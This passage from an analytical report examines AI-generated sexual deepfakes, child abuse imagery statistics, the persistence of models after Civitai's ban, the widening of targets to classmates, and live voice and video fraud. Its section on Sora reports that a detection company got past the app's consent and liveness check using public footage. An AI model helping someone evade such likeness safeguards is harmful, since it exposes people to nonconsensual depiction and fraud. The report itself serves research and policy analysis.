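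Still images have since returned in larger numbers. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That count excludes videos, so it doesn't show whether offenders went back to still images or made more of both. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), a British service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken down had received 420 reports of images that the children believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

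The IWF's totals depend on what the public reports and where the analysts look. The files from 2025 came from only 491 reports, so a few large collections could shift the yearly figure considerably. The increase from 13 videos to 3,443 is too large to be a result of how analysts searched, but the smaller changes in still images might be.

### After Civitai's ban

Civitai once encouraged models of real people by letting users post "bounties", paid in a virtual currency, for the best model of a person they named (*404 Media's Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*). In spring 2025, payment companies began pressing the site to change its rules. Civitai first made content showing real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money on it. From 23 May, the site could no longer take card payments. That month it banned all models of real people, citing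 the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Tensor.Art, a similar site, also restricted models of celebrities.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. But it had announced the ban in advance, and users organised to save what they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of the deleted models, identified with the researchers' list, were on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". A separate website listed what each file really was. At least a tenth of the deleted models therefore survived, probably the most popular ones, since people tend to save what they use. Hugging Face left some of them up for nearly five months despite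 repeated removal requests.

Wang and colleagues found the same persistence. Of the 23,947 models they collected, 12% had been banned on their original site but were still available through an archive that publishes no content policy. They also found a surge of uploads to that archive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its general rules, and describe it as a mass migration. Mass copying seems a better description, because the archive only lists models from elsewhere, and the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Just 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 archived files that the researchers traced to Hugging Face, so a site that wanted to interrupt the copying could start with those accounts.

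In July and August 2025, people on 4chan briefly shared more tools for making fake nudes. *It Takes a Forum* tentatively links this increase to Civitai's ban two months earlier. The increase could have been brief because demand faded or because everyone soon had what they wanted.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested the effect of two other events that spring. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including fakes, without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes shut down. The researchers followed three other sites where people share or request sexual deepfakes. For each deepfake section, they built a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of ordinary pornographic sections on the same site that had closely tracked it until then. They estimated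 the effect from the gap that opened afterwards between the deepfake section and its control.

The deepfake section of one site had about 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control and 111 more newly active contributors. A request board on 4chan had about 3,300 more posts a week, and 86% of the 1,000 opening posts the researchers read there were requests for fake sexual images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved the activity elsewhere without reducing it.

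The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users are unlikely to account for an increase more than five times as large on a single site. That section also began to pull ahead of its synthetic control in March, before either event. Better image and video generators could have caused much of the growth, and a comparison with ordinary pornography can't separate their effect from that of the new law, because ordinary pornography gains little from better generators. The study found no visible decline after the law or the shutdown, but it doesn't show what would have happened without them.

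### The cat out of the bag

These findings support what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. The argument is that Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are already in circulation, so if one developer filters its training data or one site removes its models, abusers will switch to another developer's model or another site. The careful company therefore takes on a burden without protecting anyone.

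Kamachee and colleagues reply, much as Ajder does, that added obstacles reduce harm even if determined people get round them. They compare this with online piracy, where anyone can still find a pirated film, but one review concluded that removing links to pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, because casual users gave up. Many people who make fake nudes are teenagers with little technical skill, who should be at least as easy to deter. Grok's output fell sharply once X charged for it, which also suggests that obstacles reduce misuse.

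They also argue that early releases set lasting habits. In December 2023, researchers found child abuse images in the dataset used to train the first Stable Diffusion models. The dataset's makers released a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still use models trained on the original. This supports taking care before a release, but it equally supports the other side's point that nobody can undo a careless one.

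Much of the evidence about persistence comes from forums and archives, whose users are the most committed. Casual abusers who gave up would not appear there, so friction could be working well even if every forum grew. The supply chain may pose a more serious problem for friction. A boy who undresses a classmate's photograph with an app has probably never visited Civitai. The app's maker is the one who has to get past a removal there, and the maker has a financial incentive to do so and needs only one working copy of a model. Friction at the distribution sites should therefore deter hobbyists who want a model of a particular woman, but do much less to stop the boy. The obstacles that matter for him are restrictions by app stores, advertising services and payment services, or a base model so poor at sexual images that every app built on it is worse.

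Some lawmakers have begun to target the supply of models. Britain now has offences covering models made to generate child abuse imagery, and since 2025 an Arkansas law has let the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if it lacked reasonable safeguards. It is unclear whether such measures affect casual users, but the ban of May 2025 offers a way to test this. If removing 50,000 models made undressing apps worse, more expensive or fewer over the following months, restricting supply affects users further downstream than the supply diagram suggests. Nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

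## Does needing less material about a person widen who is targeted?

The first face-swapped videos required thousands of pictures of the person being copied, and few people except celebrities had appeared on film that often. A boy using an app to make a fake nude of a classmate needs only one photograph of her. This suggests that abuse should spread from celebrities to private people as copying a likeness takes less material. Giorgio Patrini, who ran the deepfake-detection company Sensity, made this argument in 2020 about a bot that turned photographs of women into fake nudes. In BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea*, he said that so many of the victims were private individuals because "only one profile picture from Facebook is enough".

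### From thousands of pictures to one

Early face-swapping programs trained a new network for each target. The network's encoder learned to reduce any face to a description of its pose and expression, and a decoder learned to draw one particular person from such a description. To make a video, the program encoded each frame of a performer and had the target's decoder draw the result. A decoder draws well only the angles, expressions and lighting in its training pictures. Experienced users therefore advised beginners to gather 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024).

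Those numbers were easier to reach than they sound, because every frame of a video counts as a picture. Three minutes of film at 25 frames a second gives 4,500 frames, so a man with holiday videos of a former girlfriend could reach the total. Many of his frames would be nearly identical, though, and he would still have to sort and align them. Forum members shared ready-made sets of celebrity faces, mostly for free, but labour for new sets was scarce, and only 8% of the 326 threads asking for one received a link to a file-sharing site.

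DeepNude, an undressing app released in June 2019, needed only one photograph because it kept the original face and generated a body to replace the clothes, using what it had learned from pictures of other women.

Putting a person into an entirely new scene took longer to become easy. DreamBooth needed three to five photographs in August 2022, and people who make adapters of real individuals have typically used about 20. Encoders like those Garibi and colleagues study reduced this to one or a few pictures, with no training for each person. VALL-E showed in January 2023 that three seconds of audio could be enough to imitate a voice, where earlier systems had generally trained on minutes or hours of a speaker's recordings.

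| Date | Method | Material about the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2018 | Face swap trained for each person | 3,000–15,000 face pictures | Video with the target's face on a performer |
| June 2019 | DeepNude | One photograph | The same photograph, undressed |
| August 2022 | DreamBooth | Three to five photographs | New still pictures in any scene |
| January 2023 | VALL-E | Three seconds of speech | New speech |
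| 2023 | One-click face swaps such as Roop | One photograph | Face-swapped video, poor in difficult scenes |
| 2025 | Open image-to-video models such as Wan | One photograph | A short new video |

The amount of material needed about a person fell at different times for different outputs. If that amount determines who is targeted, private people should have become common victims of fake nude photographs from 2019, but of fake sexual videos only several years later.

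### Who appeared on MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, which opened in 2018 and closed in May 2025, was the best-known site for sexual face-swap videos. In November 2023 it held 42,986 of them, depicting 3,803 named people. Of the 1,942 people depicted most often, who accounted for more than 95% of the videos, over half were actors and 30% were musicians.

The site accepted only celebrities, which it defined as people with more than 100,000 followers on Instagram, YouTube, Twitter or Twitch, or 200,000 on TikTok. The researchers looked up 1,942 of the people depicted and found that 271 (14%) fell far short of that standard, so about 86% were public figures. They did not look up the other 1,861, most of whom appeared in very few videos. Public figures therefore made up between 44% of the people depicted, if all of those 1,861 were private, and 93%, if none were. Some of the 271 were public in the ordinary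 sense, including 38 Guatemalan newscasters with small followings, whom two users had put into more than 300 videos. The researchers found no online presence at all for 29 people.

These figures fit the hypothesis, but a site that bans private targets will show mostly celebrities however much material its tools need. Videos of strangers also attract few viewers. The site's paid requests better show what people wanted. In a sample of 263 requests, eight buyers said that the target was not a celebrity, and two described people they knew: a girl the buyer "liked" and the buyer's own partner. A seller finished the video of the partner within a week from "a few photos". A buyer who paid enough could therefore get a video made from few pictures, and the average advertised price was $87.50.

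### Sites that allowed any target

The bot Patrini was describing ran on the messaging service Telegram from July 2019 and probably used a version of DeepNude. *Automating Image Abuse* (Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli, 2020) reports a poll of the bot's users in which 70% said they used it on private individuals and 16% on celebrities. Most of the original photographs used to make the fakes in the bot's public channels appeared to come from social media or private messages. In the same period, Sensity had found that the vast majority of pornographic deepfake videos depicted famous people.

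The face-swapping tool needed thousands of pictures and was used mostly on celebrities, while the bot needed only one and was used mostly on private women. This is good evidence that needing less material widens who is targeted, although the tools differed in other ways. The bot was free and worked on a phone, whereas face-swapping took some programming skill and a powerful graphics chip. People also used the bot to make pictures for themselves, without needing an audience. The poll is also limited to what anonymous users chose to admit.

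A comparison within one site removes some of these differences. *From Celebrities to Anyone* covers 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Users post photographs and ask others, called "wizards", to make sexual fakes from them. The board has no rule against private targets. Non-celebrities were the subjects of 55.8% of the 24,105 fakes and 74.8% of the 16,876 requests.

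As expected, methods that need more pictures of a person were used more on celebrities. Of the adapters that users shared on the board for making sexual pictures of a particular person, 98.6% were of female celebrities, whose photographs are plentiful. SDXL, the base model for many of these adapters, made 36.4% of the celebrity images but 18.2% of the others. Videos, which usually start from a single photograph, depicted private people in 60.3% of cases, compared with 53.5% for still images. These gaps are modest, and the software that sorted celebrities from others was right only 88% of the time in a test on 100 images. But the methods were compared on the same site, over the same weeks and under the same rules, so this is the most direct evidence that the number of pictures a method needs affects whom people use it on.

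Lack of material no longer seems to prevent people from getting fakes of private individuals. Requesters got a matching fake in 25.2% of cases when they asked for a celebrity and in 21.7% when they asked for someone else. The gap would probably be much larger if a few photographs were not enough to make a fake.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* also describes a shift over time, from 4.7% private targets in earlier studies to 55.8%. That comparison is much weaker, because MrDeepFakes banned private targets and 4chan does not. The MrDeepFakes study also put 14% of its targets below its celebrity threshold. The 4.7% figure matches the share of that study's targets who were not women, which may be a coincidence.

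### Classmates in surveys and school cases

Surveys avoid the bias of any one site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that somebody had generated intimate images of them without consent. Hardly any of those roughly 350 people can have been famous. Even if half of them misunderstood the question or answered carelessly, the remaining rate would imply far more private victims in the wider population than the few thousand people shown on MrDeepFakes.

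Children report similar or higher rates. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) describes a study across 11 countries which estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was 1 child in 25. WIRED's *The Deepfake Nudes Crisis in Schools Is Much Worse Than You Thought* cites a survey in Spain in which one in five young people said someone had made sexual deepfakes of them, and a finding by the child-protection group Thorn that one in eight teenagers knew a victim.

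These results are hard to reconcile. Suppose that victims were spread evenly and that each teenager heard about every case among 30 classmates. If a share $p$ of teenagers were victims, the share who knew at least one would be

$$1-(1-p)^{30}.$$

Thorn's one in eight then implies that about 1 teenager in 225 was a victim, while the Spanish figure implies that almost every teenager knew a victim. The true rate is probably higher than 1 in 225, because victims often keep quiet and cases cluster in particular schools. But a gap this large suggests that the surveys measured different things or reached very different groups. They show that there are many private victims, but give little indication of exactly how many.

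The school cases show more clearly who the abusers are. NCMEC's *The Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) reports that somebody made fake nudes of 44 girls at a high school in Cascade, Iowa, from photographs the girls had posted on social media. Prosecutors charged four male classmates. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* collects such cases from 28 countries and notes that explicit deepfakes have also targeted teachers, local officials and researchers. WIRED, which worked on the count with Indicator, says it covers publicly reported incidents, mostly in English. UNICEF's estimate for one year in 11 countries is nearly 1,900 times that count, so a rise in press reports could easily reflect better reporting.

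The timing suggests that easily available apps did more to widen who is targeted than the drop in the number of photographs needed. DeepNude needed only one photograph in June 2019, but the first school cases to attract worldwide coverage, in Spain and New Jersey, came in the autumn of 2023. DeepNude ran on Windows and Linux computers, and its owners took it offline after five days and 95,000 downloads. By 2025 a schoolboy could find an undressing app through an advertisement and pay as little as six cents a picture. He still needed only one photograph, but the tools took less skill, cost less and were easier to hear about. No survey from before 2019 included a comparable question, so nobody can say how much each cause contributed to the increase since then.

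### Voices from short recordings

Three seconds of speech is about the length of a voicemail greeting, so cloning from short samples makes it possible to copy almost anyone's voice. But the best-documented voice fakes imitated people with power. Fortune (2019) described criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice and got $243,000 from the company, more than three years before VALL-E. However, according to a report that Fortune quoted, nobody had produced concrete evidence of synthetic audio in such cases.

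In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning it, and the US communications regulator fined him $6 million. Biden was already a possible target before short-sample cloning, because many hours of his speech were public. Kramer needed a voice that thousands of strangers would recognise and obey, so a private person's voice would not have worked.

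A fake voice works only on listeners who know the original, so the choice of whose voice to clone depends on whom the caller wants to deceive. Cloning from a few seconds of audio should widen the range of people whose voices are cloned mainly in fraud against their relatives and colleagues, where the caller needs the voice of someone who isn't a public figure. This inference is plausible but has little data behind it, because there is no archive of such calls comparable to MrDeepFakes.

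Voice companies protect famous people better than private ones. ElevenLabs, a leading voice company, responded to election fakes in early 2024 by blocking clones of some candidates' voices. A company can keep a list of candidates but not of all private people, who depend instead on consent checks. At the company behind Alania-2, these checks are weakest for the method that needs the least audio, and anyone running an open model at home can skip them.

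### Sora's consent check

OpenAI tried to require people's consent before its video app Sora could copy them. The app, released with the Sora 2 model on 30 September 2025, had a feature called "cameo", in which users recorded themselves. The app scanned their faces and ran a liveness check to test whether a real person was in front of the camera. Users then chose who could put them in videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app blocked all other videos of real people and restricted uploads of photographs of them. In OpenAI's tests, the filters stopped 98.4% of unsafe sexual videos that used somebody's likeness.

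*OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports that Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got past the check within 24 hours by using public footage of chief executives and entertainers. It succeeded with every person it tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated system to do so, while Reality Defender's chief executive thought any clever 15-year-old could do it. Reality Defender chose well-known people, so the test doesn't show how easily an abuser could impersonate a neighbour who rarely appears on video.

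Other people used the feature as OpenAI had designed it, and the results were still unpleasant. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone use her cameo and found that a stranger had made her appear pregnant. His other videos were all of women with large pregnant bellies, so she concluded that they were fetish content. Willison (2025), who quotes her, doubts that any classifier could catch every fetish, since such videos need not contain nudity. The boxer Jake Paul also let anyone use his cameo, and Scientific American describes videos of him shoplifting and giving make-up lessons, which he treated as a joke. Futurism's *It's Just a Jake* reports that a stalker of the journalist Taylor Lorenz was using Sora to make videos of her, though it isn't clear whether she had ever made a cameo.

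Dead people could not consent to being depicted or refuse it. Sora users made what OpenAI called "disrespectful depictions" of Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI temporarily blocked his likeness, according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*.

These are individual cases, not a total count, but they fit Sora's design. Most of the known targets were people with a public profile who had let strangers use their likeness, or people whose footage was already public. Requiring a live recording raised the amount of material an abuser needed, so the boy with one photograph of a classmate would have had trouble using Sora.

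OpenAI then lowered the requirement in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, which allowed users to make videos from photographs of family and friends once they had stated that those people consented. It promised stricter filters for such videos than for cameos, which OpenAI had renamed "characters". The change might have shown whether private people would then be targeted, but OpenAI announced the end of Sora the next day. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to save computing power and narrow its focus, and does not mention misuse as a reason. The app closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the date for ending developers' access to the model.

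### Gender and relationships

Critics of the hypothesis can point out that the gender of the targets has hardly changed, regardless of how many pictures the tools need. Copying a man's face takes no more material than copying a woman's.

| Source of targets | Material typically needed | Share who were women |
|---|---|---|
| MrDeepFakes, 2023 | Thousands of pictures | 95% |
| Downloadable models that Hawkins and colleagues examined | About 20 pictures | 96% |
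| Paid requests ("bounties") on Civitai | About 20 pictures | 90% |
| Telegram bot, 2020 | One photograph | All, because it worked only on women |

The data on downloadable models come from Hawkins and colleagues, who found targets ranging from celebrities to Instagram users with few followers. The data on bounties come from *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), which counted 289 requests for models of women, 31 for men and one for a non-binary person. Most of those requests were not openly sexual, so they are weaker evidence about sexual abuse than the other rows. Makers of undressing tools reinforce the pattern by building for this demand. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* finds that current bots still target women by default.

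Relationships further narrow who is targeted. *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) describes Riya, a 23-year-old university student who was outspoken in several voluntary organisations. Some of her peers circulated sexual images with her face on them, she was pressured to resign from every organisation, and her mother told her to give up her studies. Anyone with her picture could have made the images, but the people who did so knew her, and she had a position they could take from her. The relationship is part of the appeal for some of the most active wizards on 4chan, who accept requests only for people the requester knows. Two of them promise better odds to requesters who name the woman and explain the relationship.

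Abuse of acquaintances is also older than the technology. The Verge (2020) noted that forum users were already trading fake nudes, made without AI, of celebrities and people they knew. Anyone skilled with Photoshop could always make these from one photograph. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, finds that abusers were taking everyday pictures from women's social media accounts before image generators existed. Later, a Telegram room with more than 220,000 participants offered a bot that returned a sexual fake within seven seconds of receiving a photograph. Like Photoshop, the bot required one photograph, but its users did not need to know how to edit it.

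The evidence therefore supports the hypothesis in a limited form. Methods that need many pictures push abusers towards celebrities, as the adapters on 4chan suggest. Removing that need lets abusers choose people they know, but it does not create the wish to target them. The move from 20 photographs to one probably mattered less than the move from a skilled editor to an app, since most teenagers had already posted 20 photographs. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cites Thorn's finding that the few adolescents who admit making fake nudes of their peers give arousal, curiosity, peer pressure, revenge and bullying as their reasons. Most of those motives concern a particular person, so a celebrity would be a poor substitute.

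## Does real-time output produce a different kind of fraud?

Someone who doubts a voice on the phone can ask the caller a question. A recording of a cloned voice will fail this test unless the fraudster guessed the question, but a system that generates speech during the call can reply. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong security minister's written answer to a legislator in June 2024, includes similar police advice for video calls. The police suggest testing the other person's identity through conversation, or asking them to turn their head and watching for anything odd. Impostors who can generate a face or voice live may pass checks that would expose a recording.

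*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two tactics. In "appropriated likeness", the output depicts a real person statically, as in a fake picture of a celebrity in a country they never visited. In "impersonation", someone uses the output to act as that person in real time, which Marchal and colleagues think can easily mislead people because it resembles everyday experience. This suggests that real-time output should produce its own kind of fraud. However, their example of impersonation is the Biden robocall, a 40-second recording that could not respond to voters. Since a fake can seem live without being able to respond, a better test of each case is whether the fraud needed the fake to respond to its target.

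### How much delay a conversation tolerates

People usually reply to each other very quickly. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was 0 to 200 milliseconds. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, allows far more time, counting a reply as late only from 2.75 seconds, or from 4 seconds if the agent had to use another program first. The benchmark's designers chose these limits, and a fraudster may get away with longer pauses by blaming a bad line.

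A fraudster can fake a voice live in two ways. In *voice conversion*, a person talks and software changes the sound into somebody else's voice. The person supplies the answers, so the software adds only a short delay. *RT-VC* (2025) breaks this delay into three parts:

$$L = t_{\text{lookahead}} + t_{\text{chunk}} + t_{\text{processing}} = 32 + 15 + 14.4 = 61.4 \text{ ms}.$$

The program listens 32 milliseconds ahead of the sound it is converting, collects speech in 15-millisecond pieces, and takes 14.4 milliseconds to process each piece on an ordinary Apple processor. *MeanVC* (2025) has a delay of about 212 milliseconds, mostly because it collects speech in longer pieces. *Zero-VC* (2026) uses no lookahead and has a delay of 20 milliseconds, excluding processing time. The phone network adds some delay to all of these, but a listener would probably not notice the conversion from the timing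 alone.

The alternative is an automated agent, in which a language model decides what to say. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes the listener's wait as a sum:

$$T = t_{\text{end of turn}} + t_{\text{recognition}} + t_{\text{language model}} + t_{\text{synthesis}} + t_{\text{playback}} .$$

The system has to decide when the caller has finished speaking, turn the speech into text, start writing a reply, turn that into sound, and play it. Some newer models take in and produce speech directly.

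Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the full wait a listener hears. They played the same recorded lines to three agents negotiating freight prices in Spanish, and the median waits were 2.4, 2.6 and 3.1 seconds. About two-thirds of the replies from the two agents with separate stages involved a call to another program, which added roughly a second. Detecting whether the caller had finished could take even longer. One agent usually took about 0.6 seconds, but in 31% of its replies it classified the caller as still talking and waited 2.5 seconds.

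Developers' figures can make these systems look faster than they seem to a listener. OpenAI gives a delay of about 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, its speech model, and the model's timestamps matched that figure. The listener waited 2.4 seconds, largely because the sound had to travel to OpenAI's service and back. The agents also handled small interjections badly. When the recorded caller said "ok" while the agent was talking, the two agents with separate stages sometimes took it as acceptance of the price. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that this led to a registered agreement in 5 of those agents' 30 calls, but in none of GPT-Live's 15. An attentive victim might notice such mistakes more readily than a flaw in the voice.

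Live video is harder to generate than live sound, but it no longer needs a data centre. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a face-swapping system that produces 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card and stays stable for up to ten minutes. Older public tools can already swap a face during a video call.

*Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether random instructions to turn the head, change expression or cover part of the face expose live face-swapping tools. Six volunteers took part in 108 live sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with somebody else's face. Given one fake and one genuine session, a detector gave the fake the higher score 87.8% of the time when people held still and 98.8% when they followed instructions. The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 fakes and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine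 sessions. The fakes typically took about a second longer to satisfy the check.

The Hong Kong police advice therefore still has some value against live fakes, although a live swap can follow an instruction that would defeat a recording. Not every instruction helps, since the detector did worse against one of the two tools when volunteers covered part of their faces than when they held still. The sample was small, and Firc and colleagues left out sessions in which the person ran out of time.

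### The Arup transfer

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design company, made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million) after a video meeting with someone who appeared to be the chief financial officer. According to the police, everyone else in the meeting was fake. Firc and colleagues cite the case as evidence of the threat to live identity checks, but the police account doesn't support that.

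HKFP (2024) reported the first police briefing, in which a senior officer said the fraudsters had made the videos beforehand from public footage and that these involved no dialogue with the victim. The government's written answer in June gave the same account in more detail. The fraudster sent an email in the finance chief's name, invited the employee to a group meeting about confidential transactions, and played the fake meeting. He then ended it on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

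The recording worked, and a live deepfake would have added little, because the fraudsters had arranged a meeting in which questions would be unusual. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the fake finance chief spent most of the time giving instructions and left in a hurry. A police inspector explained that subordinates generally don't interrupt their bosses.

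The Standard also mentions one-to-one video conferences with Hong Kong staff but does not say whether the fraudsters generated those live. Arup told Fortune (2024) only that "fake voices and images were used". The fraudsters may have used live generation somewhere in the scheme, but the group meeting that made the case famous did not require it.

A recording can also deceive someone for longer than one might expect. In May 2024 an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake finance chief and lost almost HK$4 million. The police believe the fraudster altered public videos and played them back.

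The city's earliest detected case is a better candidate for live generation. Between September 2022 and July 2023, a syndicate used a face-swapping program and stolen identities to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000, a thousandth of the Arup loss. The government didn't say in its answer whether the swaps ran live, but a lender that asks applicants to move in front of the camera would give fraudsters a reason to do it, and impersonating a boss wouldn't help them pass a loan company's automatic check.

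These cases are rare compared with ordinary phone fraud. Hong Kong government figures for 2024 show three fraud cases involving deepfakes and 9,204 telephone deception cases, which cost HK$2.91 billion.

### Relatives, partners and job applicants

In a family-emergency call, the caller claims to be a relative in trouble who needs money at once. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, says that fraudsters use voice cloning for such calls and puts reported losses at over $5 million. It isn't clear whether that figure includes calls made without AI. Victims can usually report only that the voice sounded right, and few probably recorded the call, so complaints contain little information about how the fraudster produced the voice.

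A scammer who wants a parent to believe their child is in trouble may need only a recording, because the supposed child can cry for a few seconds without answering questions before an accomplice takes over as a lawyer or police officer. A good mimic on a bad line may also be enough. Live voice conversion would matter if the parent kept the supposed child talking, and current systems have short enough delays to make that practical.

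Fraudsters have a stronger reason to use live video in romance scams, because a victim who has exchanged messages for weeks may ask for a call. A recording can't hold a conversation, but a hired accomplice could do so without any software if the profile had used the accomplice's photographs from the start. A live face swap would let the fraudster keep using a more attractive stranger's photographs, or let one person play several partners. However, the FBI's account of AI in these scams describes fake profiles and chatbot-written scripts, so it isn't evidence that live swaps caused the losses.

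Job interviews are the clearest case where a recording won't work, because the applicant doesn't know what the employer will ask. The FBI describes interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice, or a cough or sneeze is heard but not seen. One would expect live voice conversion to produce these mismatches, but a second person talking off camera would produce them too. The FBI also leaves the cause open, referring to voice spoofing, "or potentially voice deepfakes".

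The job applicant also has an easier task than the fake relative. The interviewer has never met the applicant, so the voice only has to sound natural and the face only has to match the documents the applicant supplies. A human stand-in could also do this, at least until the employer compares the new hire with the person interviewed.

| Case | Evidence of live generation | Would a recording be enough? | Would a human impostor be enough? |
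|---|---|---|---|
| Arup group meeting | None; police say the fraudsters played a recording | Yes | Probably not on video |
| Online loans in Hong Kong | Face swapping, perhaps live | Only if the check asks for nothing unexpected | No, if the lender compares faces well |
| Family-emergency call | Victims' reports of a familiar voice | Often | Sometimes |
| Romance fraud | None in the FBI's account | Not for a real conversation | Yes, if the profile shows the accomplice |
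| Job interview | Mismatched lips and sounds | No | Usually |

### What the FBI counts as AI-related

In 2025 the FBI's centre received just over a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, as AI-related. The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence.

| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
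|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Email payment fraud | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance, including family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| All types | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

These shares could be wrong in either direction. The FBI points out that many victims don't realise AI was involved, and a successful voice clone is the kind of AI they would miss. But someone who lost money on a fake "AI trading" scheme would probably mention AI even if the fraudster had never used a model. Such reports may explain part of the investment losses, which make up 71% of all AI-related losses. The label is also new, so there are no earlier totals to compare with.

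The employment row is even less informative about fake applicants. People aged 17 or under filed 246 of the employment complaints, and they were almost certainly not employers, so the row must include job seekers who were cheated. The FBI also says that fake applicants generally seem to want access to private computer networks, a harm that dollar totals mostly leave out.

None of the figures separates live output from recordings or text. Most of the money lost to AI-related fraud went to investment scams, for which the FBI describes fake videos of celebrities and chatbots that generate thousands of varied conversations. Those methods don't require an impostor who can answer aloud, although the FBI also mentions endorsements in video calls.

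### Whether listeners can tell

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service and tested 604 listeners in two experiments. In one, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They answered "same" about 80% of the time when the pair was a real voice and its clone, but typically for only 11% of pairs of different but similar speakers.

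In the other experiment, 300 people judged single clips as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. This is better than guessing but not much use on the phone. If one call in 100 used a clone, and listeners did as well as they did in the experiment, the share of suspected calls that were really fake would be

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.608}{0.01\times 0.608+0.99\times 0.326}\approx 1.8\%.$$

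Listeners would raise more than 50 false alarms for each clone they caught, and would probably stop trusting their suspicions.

Other experiments also suggest that people struggle to tell cloned voices from real ones. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that clones made from about four minutes of speech could sound as real as human recordings. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 participants did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls. Brief training doesn't seem to help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but did not make the listeners better at identifying them.

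These experiments used recordings of people the listeners didn't know. A mother may recognise her son's voice far better than a stranger would, though panic and a poor line would make it harder. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer clips more accurately, so the length of a live call, which can go on for minutes, may also help the listener. On a live call, the listener can judge pauses, interruptions and answers as well as the sound of the voice.

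The same experiments show little about whether an automated caller can persuade anyone. In Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners who had not yet been told that some voices were artificial rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones, and some of the AI voices as more trustworthy. A trustworthy voice may help a fraudster, but rating a voice after hearing one sentence is very different from sending money. Popoca Moran and colleagues chose not to measure how well their agents negotiated, and *Can You Tell It's AI?* covered only the first 10 to 15 seconds of each call, before any serious persuasion would begin.

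### Compared with email payment fraud

In email payment fraud, which the FBI calls business email compromise, a criminal poses as a boss or supplier and asks for a transfer. This fraud doesn't require a live face or voice, and it cost victims $3.05 billion in 2025. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints mentioned AI. Even if victims had missed nine out of ten uses of AI, and the missed cases were as costly on average as the ones they noticed, AI would account for about a tenth of the losses.

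The 135 complaints involved more money on average, about $224,000 each compared with $123,000 for all email payment fraud. A convincing voice or video may help criminals obtain larger sums. Criminals may also put more effort into large thefts, or a few large losses may have raised the average.

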